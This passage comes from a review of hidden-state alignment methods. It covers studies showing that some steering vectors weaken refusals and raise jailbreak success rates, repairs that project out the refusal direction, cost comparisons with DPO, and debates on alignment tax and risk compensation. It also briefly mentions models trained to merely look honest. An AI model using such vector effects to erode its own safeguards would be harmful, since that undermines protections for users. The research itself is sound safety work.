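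If the first few words are the cause, an ordinary prompt that demands JSON might weaken refusals too. The main experiments, which compare steered models with unsteered ones, don't test this. Xiong and colleagues cite earlier findings that fine-tuning on harmless data can erode refusals, and that DPO can do so even when it is used to teach a model to refuse. They recommend repeating safety tests whenever a vector, its layer or its strength changes. In a preliminary trial, they mixed harmful prompts into the data for the compliance vector, which reduced the damage while preserving the vector's usefulness.

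### An audit of six models

The JSON result raises the question of which vectors will turn out to be dangerous. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (March 2026), Li, Fastowski and colleagues looked for a way to predict this. They tested CAA vectors for traits such as flattery, openness and self-awareness on six chat models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They gave the models harmful requests from JailbreakBench, both in plain form and with two simple, published jailbreak templates.

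Depending on the trait, steering raised the attack success rate by as much as 57 percentage points or lowered it by as much as 50. It was hard to predict from a trait's meaning whether the rate would rise or fall. Vectors for flattery and openness generally made models easier to jailbreak, as one might expect, but a vector for coordinating with other AI systems made them harder to jailbreak.

Li and colleagues found that the angle between a steering vector and the model's refusal direction predicted the effect much better. The refusal direction is a single direction in the hidden states that earlier research had found to control much of a chat model's refusal behaviour. One can estimate it by subtracting the average hidden state for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones. Steering vectors that pointed partly against this direction weakened refusals, and vectors that pointed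 partly along it strengthened them. With one of the jailbreak templates, the angle explained at least 85% of the variation in five of the six models, but almost none in the smallest, Qwen 3B.

The next table gives the average size of the change in attack success rate, in percentage points, over all traits and strengths, counting increases and decreases alike. The last column shows how much smaller the change became after a repair that Li and colleagues tried.

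| Model | Plain requests | First template | Second template | Reduction after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 3.65 | 1.43 | 3.34 | 11% |
| Qwen 7B | 2.87 | 13.45 | 8.21 | 20% |
| Qwen 14B | 3.33 | 20.64 | 15.56 | 20% |
| Qwen 32B | 2.21 | 12.74 | 17.85 | 19% |
| Llama 7B | 1.54 | 2.82 | 4.88 | 25% |
| Gemma 7B | 4.20 | 5.64 | 4.28 | 15% |

The table only partly supports Li and colleagues' conclusion that the effects grow with model size. On plain requests, the largest Qwen model changed the least. With the first template, the effect peaked at 14 billion parameters, while with the second it rose with each increase in model size. The larger Qwen models also resisted the templates better before steering, which left their rates more room to rise. The three 7-billion-parameter models also differ a good deal from one another, so model family matters as well as size.

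The audit also measured false refusals, meaning refusals of harmless requests. A vector toward opposing LGBTQ rights, which points partly along the refusal direction, sharply increased false refusals in the Qwen models. The self-awareness vector, which points against that direction, reduced them. A vector that points partly along the refusal direction looks safe in a jailbreak test but makes the model less useful.

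### Why the first repair was incomplete

If overlap with the refusal direction causes the harm, removing the overlap should prevent it. For a steering vector $v$ and a refusal direction $\hat r$ of length 1, the repaired vector is

$$v^{\perp}=v-(v\cdot\hat r)\,\hat r.$$

In a toy model with two numbers per hidden state, let the steering vector be $v=(-3,4)$ and the estimated refusal direction be $\hat r=(1,0)$. Their overlap is −3, so steering works against refusal, and the repair removes this overlap by changing the vector to $(0,4)$. Suppose, however, that the direction that actually governs refusals is $(0.8,-0.6)$, which is close to $\hat r$. The original vector's overlap with this direction is −4.8, and the repaired vector's is −2.4, so half of the original push against refusal remains.

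In the audit, the repair removed an average of 11% to 25% of the change in attack success rates. This consistent reduction is evidence that the refusal direction causes part of the effect. Li and colleagues suggest that the rest may remain because refusal depends on several directions, or because later layers recreate the component that the repair removed.

### A learned repair

Li and Kasneci (2026), two members of the same team, report a much more complete repair in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, which ICML 2026 lists under its subtitle, *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible*. They still remove one direction from the steering vector, but find it by training. They call the method Constrained Ablation for Safe Steering (CAST), an abbreviation it shares with two unrelated methods covered earlier.

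Training adjusts the removed direction to minimise

$$\mathcal L_{\text{safety}}+\lambda_e(\mathcal L_{\text{effect}}-\varepsilon_e)+\lambda_f(\mathcal L_{\text{false}}-\varepsilon_f).$$

The first term is high if refusal words become less likely on harmful requests than in the unsteered model. The second measures how much the repaired vector's output differs from the original vector's on prompts about the target behaviour. The third measures any increase in refusal words on harmless requests. The constants $\varepsilon_e$ and $\varepsilon_f$ set the acceptable limit for each side effect. When one exceeds its limit, the training procedure raises the corresponding weight, $\lambda_e$ or $\lambda_f$, until the side effect is back within its limit.

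The toy vector shows why these limits are necessary. Removing the direction $(0.8,-0.6)$ from $(-3,4)$ leaves $(0.84,1.12)$. This eliminates the overlap with refusal, but it also reduces the second number from 4 to 1.12, which weakens the intended behaviour if that number represents it. A real hidden state has thousands of dimensions, so training is more likely to find a direction that preserves the intended effect.

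Li and Kasneci steered three chat models with CAA vectors for corrigibility (accepting correction by humans), power-seeking and self-awareness. They tested the models on plain harmful requests and six kinds of jailbreak, three of which were not used in training. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, first averaged over behaviours and tests, then for the worst combination.

| Version | Qwen 7B, mean | Worst | Qwen 14B, mean | Worst | Llama 3.1 8B, mean | Worst |
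|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 24.5 | 43.5 | 9.0 | 20.6 | 1.5 | 4.7 |
| Original vector | 35.0 | 63.5 | 26.8 | 59.5 | 12.5 | 51.2 |
| Known refusal direction removed | 33.6 | 61.4 | 18.8 | 35.9 | 10.8 | 51.4 |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7 | 29.5 | 7.5 | 20.3 | 2.3 | 8.3 |

Removing the known refusal direction undid 13% of the average increase on Qwen 7B, 45% on Qwen 14B and 15% on Llama. Removing the learned direction undid all of it on the Qwen models and 93% on Llama. The two papers therefore agree about the simpler repair and differ only in what they remove. The known direction is the best single direction for controlling refusals in general, but a particular steering vector may disturb a different direction more.

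The repaired vectors kept most of their intended effect, producing on average 105% of the original change in behaviour on Qwen 7B, 88% on Qwen 14B and 113% on Llama. False refusals stayed almost unchanged on everyday instructions. On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, Llama's false refusal rate was up to about four points higher with the repaired vectors than with the originals, but no repaired vector exceeded the unsteered model's rate by more than 3.2 points.

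Li and Kasneci's experiments suggest that the harmful part of a vector is less separable from the useful part than they describe. When they dropped the limit on false refusals for one Llama vector, false refusals rose 13 points above the unsteered model's rate. When they dropped both limits, false refusals rose by 50 points. The safety term also rewards refusing more often than the unsteered model does, which probably explains why the repaired vectors made both Qwen models safer than they were without steering. The procedure can therefore turn a vector into a mild safety intervention as well as remove its harmful part.

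The geometric explanation fits the Qwen models better than Llama. If a vector weakened refusals only because it pointed against one direction, subtracting it should strengthen them. That mostly held for the Qwen models, but on Llama, strong steering raised the success rates of several jailbreaks whether the researchers added or subtracted the vector. This resembles the general loss of ability in Wolf and colleagues' theory, with refusal as one of the skills that strong steering disrupts. The learned repair reduced this damage too.

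The repair must be trained separately for each steering vector, using sets of harmful, harmless and on-topic prompts. The evidence for it covers models of up to 14 billion parameters. Neither paper comes from an independent team, so a replication by others would be valuable.

### Single behaviours and broad preferences

All five studies steer single behaviours. Wolf and colleagues steered harmfulness and racism; Siu and colleagues steered refusal, hallucination and bias; Xiong and colleagues steered compliance and JSON output; and the two papers from Li's team steered individual traits. Wolf and colleagues came closest to preference training, by contrasting good and bad responses to harmful requests. None of the studies tested a vector or adapter learned from a broad set of preference pairs such as UltraFeedback, so they don't show how RAHF, DSPA or a BiPO vector trained on general preferences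 would affect refusals.

The effect of a broad vector probably depends on the data. Movva and colleagues found that the Helpful and Harmless dialogues reward refusals of violent or illegal requests, while the LMArena votes penalise refusals. If those tendencies carry over into the hidden states, a vector from the Helpful and Harmless data would point partly along the refusal direction, and one from the LMArena data would point partly against it, much like Xiong and colleagues' compliance vector. A developer could measure that overlap before deployment. The audit suggests that this would be a useful warning on most models, but the results for Qwen 3B and Llama 3.1 show that it can't replace testing the steered model on harmful requests.

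## How much money and computation is saved

A developer who replaces DPO with a hidden-state method still has to pay for safety testing, among other things. Papers on these methods usually compare training runs, but training is often a small part of the cost of deploying an aligned model.

### The costs of an aligned deployment

The table lists the main costs and what happens to each when a representation-level method takes the place of DPO.

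| Cost | Effect of replacing DPO |
|---|---|
| Preference labels | Remain, though PaLRS and DSPA can work with 100 to 250 pairs and AlignEZ needs no human labels |
| Generating and scoring answers | Remains for anyone who builds new preference pairs; RE-Control also needs a large set of scored answers |
| Training the language model | Disappears with PaLRS, DSPA and RE-Control, but not with RAHF |
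| Tuning | Remains, with layers and strengths to choose |
| Extra networks | New: SAEs for DSPA and YaPO, a value function and reward model for RE-Control |
| Extra work per token served | New for edits during inference, zero for a merged adapter |
| Inference software | New for edits during inference, because the server has to change hidden states in mid-computation |
| Safety testing | Remains, and each new vector, layer or strength calls for another round |

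*Less Data, Better Alignment* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained Mistral-7B with DPO on 10,000 preference pairs in 2.0 hours on an A100, a widely used data-centre GPU. If GPU time costs $2 an hour and labellers earn 50 cents per comparison, the training run costs $4 and the labels cost $5,000. Both prices are assumptions, but labels would have to be 1,250 times cheaper to cost as little as the run. Even 20 trial runs to tune DPO would cost only $80. A method that needs no training but uses the same 10,000 pairs therefore saves very little money. One that needs only 250 pairs reduces the cost of labels to $125, even if its training costs as much as before.

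AI models can supply cheaper labels, but then most of the computation goes into producing the data. Yao and colleagues had Mistral write four answers to each of 13,559 prompts. Three copies of another model rated every answer for helpfulness, factuality and conciseness, and a fourth looked for flaws. Of the 54,236 answers, they kept the 1,871 that the raters agreed were clearly good or clearly bad. Generating the answers took 6.4 A100-hours, scoring them took 6.8, and training on the selected answers took 0.6. Replacing that training run with a method that used no computation would save about 4% of the total.

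### What DPO and its alternatives cost

Hidden-state methods appear to save the most when compared with PPO, but a developer with little computing power would more likely use DPO or a related method. The next table compares two sets of cost figures. ORPO combines supervised fine-tuning and preference learning in one stage. REINFORCE++ is a simpler reinforcement learning method than PPO, and SPPO trains a model on comparisons between its own answers over several rounds.

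| Method | Cost relative to SFT, Raheja and Pochhi | A100-hours, Yao and colleagues | Those hours relative to SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| ORPO | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| SimPO | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| KTO | 1.3 | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| DPO | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| PPO | 4–8 | not tested | |
| REINFORCE++ | not listed | 6.5 | 4.3 |
| SPPO | not listed | 12.0 | 8.0 |

Raheja and Pochhi give no measurements or source for their cost figures, so these are rules of thumb. Yao and colleagues report hours, but only for LoRA training of a single model, and the amount of data varied between methods. For example, SPPO used 60,000 prompts and REINFORCE++ used 10,000. The two columns of ratios differ most for KTO, which took Yao and colleagues nearly twice as long as DPO on the same number of answers.

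Counting operations gives a higher figure for DPO than either column does. By the method used earlier for DSPA, DPO takes eight operations per parameter for each token of both answers, while supervised fine-tuning takes six for each token of only the chosen answer. If the answers are equally long, DPO needs 2.7 times as many operations. Measured times may show a smaller gap because short training runs often leave a GPU partly idle.

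The cheapest training run is not always the best value. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, DPO lowered Mistral's MT-Bench score from 7.41 to 7.08, while training on the 1,871 selected answers raised it to 7.50. With Llama-3.1-8B, the costly selection didn't raise the score, which was 7.85 before training and 7.80 after. Raheja and Pochhi cite earlier research in which better preference data improved results by 8%, while using PPO instead of DPO improved them by 2.5%. Money saved on training may therefore do more good if spent on data.

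Online reinforcement learning takes much more computation when a model has to act over many steps. In *Agentic-DPO*, Chen and Yuille (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B on τ-bench retail, where a model talks to simulated customers and calls software tools to help them. Each training step with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, took 13.6 times as long as a step of supervised fine-tuning, because the model had to hold new conversations. Chen and Yuille's variant of DPO, which compares an expert's action with a mistake the model would be likely to make in the same situation, took only 1.6 times as long per step as supervised fine-tuning. The model trained with this variant completed 41.4% of the tasks, about the same as the 40.0% completed by the model trained with GRPO.

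Both ratios are for single steps, so the total for a finished model also depends on the number of steps. Chen and Yuille attribute the 1.6 to running the model on both the expert's action and the mistake, which suggests that the figure excludes the time spent sampling mistakes. Still, a hidden-state method for agents would have to compete with a form of DPO that needs little computation, as well as with GRPO. The papers that introduced RAHF, BiPO, RE-Control and DSPA do not test this.

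### When serving costs overtake the training saving

A developer pays for training once but for serving with every answer. Let $S$ be the GPU-hours saved in training and $o$ the extra time that steering adds to serving, as a fraction of the unsteered time. After a workload that would take the unsteered model $H$ GPU-hours, the net saving is

$$S-oH,$$

which reaches zero at $H=S/o$.

For Qwen3-8B, Wedgwood and colleagues used about 48 GPU-hours for DPO and 0.8 for DSPA, so the saving $S$ is 47.2 GPU-hours. If steering added 2% to serving time, it would cancel this saving after $47.2/0.02=2{,}360$ GPU-hours of serving. That is 98 days on one GPU or about one day on 100 GPUs.

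The 2% is an assumption, and *EasySteer* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) measured higher figures. It added steering to vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, and measured throughput in tokens per second with many requests running at once. The table shows how much throughput fell and how long the slowdown would take to use up a training saving of 47.2 GPU-hours.

| Steering | Throughput lost, answers up to 2,048 tokens | Break-even (GPU-hours) | Throughput lost, answers up to 128 tokens | Break-even (GPU-hours) |
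|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 4.2% | 1,070 | 10.3% | 410 |
| All 28 layers | 6.5% | 680 | 12.3% | 340 |
| Three vectors, all layers | 9.4% | 460 | 18.9% | 200 |

The break-even points are based on the percentage of added time, which is slightly larger than the percentage of lost throughput. A server with 4.2% lower throughput needs 4.4% more time for the same work.

These measurements come from a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a single A6000 GPU. Xu, Mei and colleagues used vectors filled with zeros so that steering would not change the answers' length. Adding a vector takes only a few thousand operations per layer, while a model of this size needs about three billion for each token. Most of the delay must come from the software around the addition, and the delay may be a smaller share of the total time on a larger model. But their example code runs vLLM in a mode that turns off one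 of its standard speed-ups. If the unsteered baseline ran the same way, the slowdown compared with a fully optimised server could be larger.

*Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) reports negligible overhead for fixed vectors on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, processing one request at a time on an A100. In the most similar EasySteer test, steering one layer reduced throughput by 10.6%, so the overhead evidently depends heavily on the model and software. If the overhead is negligible, the savings on training can last indefinitely.

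More elaborate edits require more computation. HyperSteer uses a second network to compute the vector, which makes processing the prompt take 3.2 to 3.5 times as long but adds nothing for each generated token. FLAS, introduced in *Beyond Steering Vector*, does extra work at every token, and the paper projects that optimisation will reduce the overhead to 18–30%. At 20%, the overhead would use up a saving of 47.2 GPU-hours after 236 hours of serving.

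Neither set of tests includes DSPA. At each token, DSPA runs an encoder with about 16,000 features on a hidden state of 4,096 numbers. The encoder has roughly 66 million parameters, or 0.8% of the 8 billion in Qwen3-8B. If this arithmetic were the only overhead, it would cancel DSPA's saving after about 5,900 GPU-hours of use, but the EasySteer measurements suggest that software delays would make this happen considerably sooner.

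The result also depends on which DPO run the developer avoids. Yao and colleagues' run took only 2.0 GPU-hours. At EasySteer's lowest measured overhead, even a method that needed no training would use up that saving after about 45 GPU-hours of running the model, which is less than two days on one GPU.

Larger models don't change the balance much, because the computation needed for training and for serving both grow roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. Suppose that a developer runs DPO on 61,000 pairs of answers, and that each answer and its prompt together contain 500 tokens. The run then processes 61 million tokens, at eight operations per parameter for each token. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the whole run takes as much computation as generating 244 million tokens. With an overhead of 4.4%, steering would add that much computation after about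 5.5 billion tokens, or 20 million answers of 275 tokens each. In practice it would probably reach that point sooner, since GPUs usually work less efficiently when generating text than when training.

### Longer and shorter answers

A change in answer length can affect total computation more than the overhead per token. Xu, Mei and colleagues used steering to stop reasoning models from overthinking mathematics problems, and they report higher accuracy with 40% fewer tokens. Even if each token took 4.4% longer, the time per answer would fall by about 37%, and steering would save computation from the first request.

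Preference training can make answers longer. On the AlpacaEval instructions, Yao and colleagues' Mistral model wrote 247 tokens per answer before training and 271 after DPO. This raises serving costs by about 10%, which is more than the overhead of steering one layer in the long-answer test. Wedgwood and colleagues found that DSPA slightly shortened the Gemma models' AlpacaEval answers. A comparison of total cost should therefore use GPU time per answer, not per token.

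### Why merging an adapter removes the overhead

A LoRA adapter adds the product of two small matrices, $B$ and $A$, to a weight matrix $W$. For a hidden state $h$,

$$Wh+B(Ah)=(W+BA)h.$$

The left side requires extra multiplications at every token. For the right side, engineers compute $W+BA$ once and store it in place of $W$. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, so does $BA$, whatever the adapter's rank. The sum therefore has the same 16.8 million entries as $W$ and takes exactly as long to use. The overhead $o$ is then zero, so serving the model never offsets the computation saved in training.

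RAHF benefits from this, but so does DPO with a LoRA adapter, so merging gives RAHF no advantage over DPO.

A fixed steering vector that acts at every token can be merged into a layer's bias in the same way, though many language models have no bias where it's needed, so engineers would have to add one. The edits in DSPA and RE-Control depend on the context, so they can't be merged.

### Who gains most

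After an edit is merged into the model's weights, it can no longer be switched on or off for each request. Such switching is valuable to a firm that needs many variants of one model. A full copy of Llama-2-7B takes about 13.5 gigabytes at half precision. A rank-8 adapter on the four attention matrices in each of its 32 layers takes 17 megabytes, and a single steering vector takes 8 kilobytes.

| Storage for 1,000 variants of Llama-2-7B | Size |
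|---|---|
| Merged models | 13.5 terabytes |
| Separate adapters | 17 gigabytes |
| Steering vectors | 8 megabytes |

One server can hold a single copy of the model and apply a different vector or separate adapter to each request. If each variant were instead a merged model, one that few customers use would either occupy a mostly idle GPU or take time to load. The advantage of vectors here is mainly over merged models, since separate DPO adapters are already small enough for most purposes.

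Having many variants can add computation and testing. A server often stores the keys and values for a prompt that many users share, such as a company's standard instructions. If steering changes the hidden states for that prompt, the keys and values in later layers differ between variants, so the server can't share them across variants. Each variant also needs safety tests. Running the 400 requests in HarmBench both unmodified and with six kinds of jailbreak would produce 2,800 answers to check for one variant and 280,000 for 100 variants. DPO variants need the same tests, but steering vectors take little money or computation to make, so developers may be tempted to create more variants.

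Small developers gain if they serve few answers. At an overhead of 4.4%, a research group that needs 100 GPU-hours of serving keeps about 43 of the 47 hours it saved. A company that needs 100,000 hours uses an extra 4,400 hours to save the same 47. For a small group, memory may matter more than hours, because it can't do a training run that doesn't fit on its GPUs.

This advantage disappears if the group has to write its own inference software. At $2 an hour, 47 GPU-hours cost $94, less than one hour of an engineer's time at $100 an hour. Ready-made tools also vary widely in speed. In the long-answer test with vectors on all layers, EasySteer produced 7,074 tokens per second, while two older steering libraries, pyreft and repeng, produced 653 and 317. Unsteered vLLM produced 7,563. A developer who switched from vLLM to repeng would need 24 times as long for the same work, and would use up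 a saving of 47 GPU-hours on work that vLLM does in about two hours. Much of that difference probably comes from the slower general-purpose library that repeng runs on.

Users with few labels save little on training by using a hidden-state method, because DPO also takes little computation on small datasets. Yao and colleagues ran DPO on 742 preference pairs built from their selected answers, which would take about nine minutes at the speed of their larger run. The reason to use a hidden-state method would then be quality, and DSPA scored higher than DPO on MT-Bench with 250 pairs on all three models. Careful data selection can also improve quality. DPO scored 7.35 on MT-Bench with the 742 selected pairs, compared with 7.08 with 10,000 ordinary ones, although the selection took more than 13 A100-hours.

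### Steering at scale and in commercial use

The largest models need several GPUs, which split the work of each layer. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to add a steering vector when the work is split this way. The server still makes only one pass through the model per token and can reuse the keys and values it has stored. The method removes a technical obstacle to steering large models, but the paper doesn't show what steering would cost in a busy commercial service.

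Xu, Mei and colleagues say EasySteer makes steering "production-ready", but they ran their speed tests on one GPU, and in their ethics statement they call the software primarily a research tool. Its ready-made vectors cover specific behaviours, such as refusal, emotional tone and writing style. A company could add these vectors to a finished model, but they are not a substitute for broad preference training.

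Raheja and Pochhi say RLHF is the approach behind GPT-4, Claude and other leading models. The papers on representation-level alignment report no case of a large developer replacing preference training with hidden-state edits. The lack of reported cases is weak evidence about commercial practice, because companies don't have to publish how they align their models.

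## Whether a lower alignment tax makes AI safer

A lower alignment tax makes AI safer only if it changes what developers do. Some developers might adopt a precaution they would otherwise have skipped. Others might use the easier method in place of stronger training, or release a model sooner because alignment has become easy. The net effect depends on how many developers respond in each way and on how well the method works.

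### Precautions that developers would otherwise skip

The argument that a lower alignment tax makes AI safer comes from the engineering of hazardous systems. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) list the cost of safety features among the factors that affect whether a system fails, and argue that designers include more safety features when they cost less. Future developers of powerful AI will weigh costs against benefits, so researchers can help now by designing safeguards that reduce a model's abilities less.

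*Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examines when a lower alignment tax makes AI safer. It assumes that a developer will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety, so techniques that sacrifice less usefulness allow more safety within that limit. Suppose a developer will delay a release by at most ten days, and preference training and jailbreak testing take six days each. The developer can do only one. If a hidden-state method that takes two days replaces preference training, there is also time for jailbreak testing.

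This assumes that the developer spends the ten days on whatever reduces risk most. Redwood Research expects this from developers who take the risks seriously but have a competitor close behind, and from those who let safety-minded employees choose which concessions to ask for. It doesn't expect this from developers who mainly want to satisfy regulators, the public or poorly informed staff. If those people ask only whether the model is "aligned", the developer can use the two-day method, skip the jailbreak tests and release the model eight days early.

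The argument is weaker for DPO because the training run costs so little that money is rarely the reason to skip it. Labels and staff time are more likely obstacles, which favours methods that need few preference pairs. Many small developers can also download a chat model that has already been through preference training. They keep the effects of that training if they do nothing, and adding a steering vector could weaken those effects.

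### The dispute over RLHF

Preference training also turns a language model into a product people want to use, so a method with a lower alignment tax may mainly speed up deployment. Researchers have already argued about this with RLHF. Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 until early 2021, defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He thinks researchers can't make much progress on harder alignment problems until someone has implemented the basic solutions. RLHF is also the basis for more ambitious proposals such as debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge.

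Christiano's critics object that RLHF makes AI more profitable and so brings dangerous capabilities closer. He replies that imitating good answers works nearly as well commercially, that others would have developed RLHF once it mattered to their business, and that holding it back would lead to a more abrupt jump later. His "wild guess" is that his work on RLHF and early language models sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

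One critic replied in the comments that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had added roughly $10 billion to investment in AI. Christiano credited ChatGPT's success mostly to its chat format, its easy access and the public's surprise at how good language models had become. Their estimates then moved closer together. The critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so an extra $10 billion would be a rise of 2% to 5%. Christiano guessed that releasing ChatGPT had brought artificial general intelligence forward by one to four weeks, while the critic guessed eight to 16 weeks. These rough guesses cover the effect of ChatGPT as a whole, and RLHF was only one part of it.

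A third participant suggested that RLHF improves good answers only modestly over supervised fine-tuning but does more to prevent bad ones, and that bad answers largely determine whether companies release a product. If so, preventing them makes a model both safer and easier to sell. The critic later cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, calling it economically unviable because it behaved so erratically in early 2023. It had apparently been trained without RLHF, but that was a guess, and another commenter blamed its behavior on poor training data.

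Another critic argued that Christiano's work was either neutral, because others would have done it anyway, or harmful, because it advanced capabilities. Christiano answered that doing something sooner has its own effects, and that one has to compare the sizes of the harm and the benefit.

Hidden-state methods probably affect both safety and the pace of the industry less than RLHF did. RLHF helped make chatbots commercially viable, whereas RAHF, BiPO and DSPA arrived when developers already had DPO. A small further reduction in the alignment tax probably does little to speed up the industry, and it probably does little for safety unless the new methods reach developers who did not adopt DPO.

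### Benchmarks that track capability

Hendrycks and Mazeika use the term "capabilities externality" for an increase in general ability that results from safety research. Their examples include training language models on people's preferences over summaries, answers and code. Users prefer smarter models, so this training can amount to making models smarter, which may help or harm safety. They therefore ask researchers to measure how a method affects both general ability and its safety goal, and to show that the method improves the balance between the two.

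Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested whether common safety benchmarks can show such an improvement. They combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score per model, using the main axis along which the models differed. They then correlated the capability scores with the models' scores on safety benchmarks, where higher always meant safer.

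| Benchmark | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of answers, rated by a model | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Human votes between two answers | 62.1% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful and power-seeking choices in games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

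For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. MT-Bench therefore ranks models much as a test of knowledge or reasoning would. The negative figures mean more capable models tended to do worse. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge measure capability, while tests of how a model tends to behave can measure something else. They warn that intuition is a poor guide to whether a test measures capability, so researchers should measure each test's correlation with capability.

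These correlations come from comparing different models, while papers on hidden-state methods usually compare versions of one model. DSPA raised Gemma-2-9B's MT-Bench score but left its multiple-choice scores nearly unchanged, so the improvement probably didn't come from greater general ability. Similarly, Ren and colleagues argue that the Brier score, a measure of how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, mostly tracks accuracy across different models but may isolate calibration across versions of one model.

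The MT-Bench gain is not evidence of safety, because more helpful or better-presented answers also score higher. Zou and colleagues' test of LoRRA on MACHIAVELLI is more informative, because the model behaved slightly better while losing almost no game reward. This is the kind of improvement Hendrycks and Mazeika ask for.

### When a safer system invites more risk

People may use a safer system more dangerously, which economists call risk compensation. A 1975 study found that drivers largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. Trammell's *Notes on risk compensation* (2024) suggests that RLHF may have had a similar effect by making some AI companies comfortable releasing more capable models.

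Trammell models a single company that chooses how far to push capabilities, $C$, after other people have done an amount of safety work, $S$. In a simple version, the company maximises

$$e^{-C/S}\,(C+k).$$

The first factor is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe, which decreases with $C$ and increases with $S$. The second is how much the company values the outcome if there is no catastrophe, where $k$ is the value it places on a world without AI compared with a catastrophe. Setting the derivative to zero gives $C=S-k$, so the company uses additional safety work to increase capabilities. The table shows the result for $k=1$ with $C$ capped at 3.

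| Safety work $S$ | Capability chosen $C$ | Probability of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% |
| 8 | 3 | 69% |
| 20 | 3 | 86% |

At first, more safety work makes a catastrophe more likely, because it leads the company to build something it otherwise wouldn't have. Once capabilities reach their limit, further safety work makes a catastrophe less likely. Trammell compares this to aviation. If aircraft still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, nobody would fly, so there would be fewer crashes. But once flying was common, safer aircraft greatly reduced the number of crashes per flight.

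The model gives an extreme result because its company considers only the trade-off in the formula and faces no regulators or competitors. Trammell takes no position on whether the effect is large for AI. *Announcing the SPT model web app for AI governance*, which presents a related model, says that risk compensation usually reduces the benefit of safety technology without eliminating it. Neither model is evidence about hidden-state methods. For those methods, the size of the effect would depend on whether a company treats a better judge score as a reason to release a more capable model.

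### Developers who upgrade and developers who downgrade

Even without risk compensation, a method with a low alignment tax can reduce safety if it replaces a more effective one. In a hypothetical example, each developer's model receives 1,000 risky requests. A model gives harmful answers to 20% of them with no alignment training, 10% with a low-tax hidden-state method and 4% with full preference training.

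A developer with no alignment method who adopts hidden-state control reduces harmful answers from 200 to 100. One who replaces preference training with hidden-state control increases them from 40 to 100. The first change prevents 100 harmful answers and the second adds 60, so five developers making the first change offset about eight making the second.

Whether a lower alignment tax makes AI safer depends heavily on how well the lower-tax method works. A worse method helps less when developers who would otherwise do no alignment adopt it, and does more harm when developers use it instead of preference training.

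| Harmful answers with the cheap method | Prevented by each upgrade | Added by each downgrade | Downgrades that five upgrades offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 140 | 20 | 35 |
| 10% | 100 | 60 | 8.3 |
| 16% | 40 | 120 | 1.7 |

Few of the papers that propose hidden-state methods measure how often the model gives harmful answers, so we don't know which row is closest to the truth. If an edit weakens refusals, as Xiong and colleagues' compliance vector did, the rate of harmful answers could exceed 20%.

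The example's least realistic assumption is that all developers have equal traffic. If one developer that downgrades serves 100 times as many requests as each of the others, its switch adds 6,000 harmful answers, and 60 small developers would have to upgrade to the 10% method to offset them. The method can also increase traffic. If alignment makes a small developer's model popular enough to double its risky requests to 2,000, and the additional requests are all new, a 10% rate again produces 200 harmful answers and the gain disappears.

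Price alone probably leads few developers to adopt weaker or stronger alignment methods. A large company has little reason to give up full preference training to save a few dozen GPU-hours, especially if the edits slow down serving. A small firm that fine-tunes a pretrained model for a specialised task is more likely to downgrade, by using a steering vector where it would otherwise have run DPO. Steering would more plausibly be an upgrade for a firm that has no preference data and no money to collect any.

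Developers can also add a hidden-state edit to full preference training without giving up the stronger method. If the edit lowers the rate of harmful answers in the example from 4% to 3%, it prevents 10 per 1,000 risky requests. That is a tenth of the benefit of upgrading from no alignment method, but a large company could bring that benefit to far more users.

### Logging, correction and labels

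Hidden-state edits might also have safety advantages unrelated to the alignment tax. An operator can record which edit was active for each request, at which layer and at what strength. With DSPA, the log can also list the features suppressed at each token. After an incident, investigators could rerun the request with the edit switched off to see whether the edit contributed. DPO changes the model's weights, so its effects can't be switched off as simply, although investigators can compare the model with a saved earlier version.

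A log of edits is much easier to interpret if the reader already understands what the edits do. If a log had recorded only that Xiong and colleagues' JSON vector was active, nobody reading it would have suspected that refusals had become less reliable. DSPA's rough feature descriptions would help only partly.

Redwood Research favours techniques that remain useful even when a company is not sincerely trying to make them work, and whose results outsiders can check. An outside auditor could still use the server's logs to confirm that a company applied a promised edit to every request, but would need separate tests to find out whether the edit made the answers safer.

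If users find a harmful behaviour after release, a company that runs its own servers can also respond faster, because it can change or withdraw a vector without retraining the model. It can do the same with an unmerged LoRA adapter about as easily, or quickly add a new system prompt or output filter. The correction itself needs safety tests, which a company might be tempted to skip in an emergency.

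Some proponents also favour steering because it doesn't rely on labelled answers. A model trained on people's judgments can learn to produce whatever earns approval, which may differ from what is true or safe. Contrast vectors like those of Zou and colleagues avoid this because they come from two opposed instructions, and no one rates the answers. In principle, researchers could use such vectors to check a model that had learned in training to look honest, and the check would fail in different ways than the training did.

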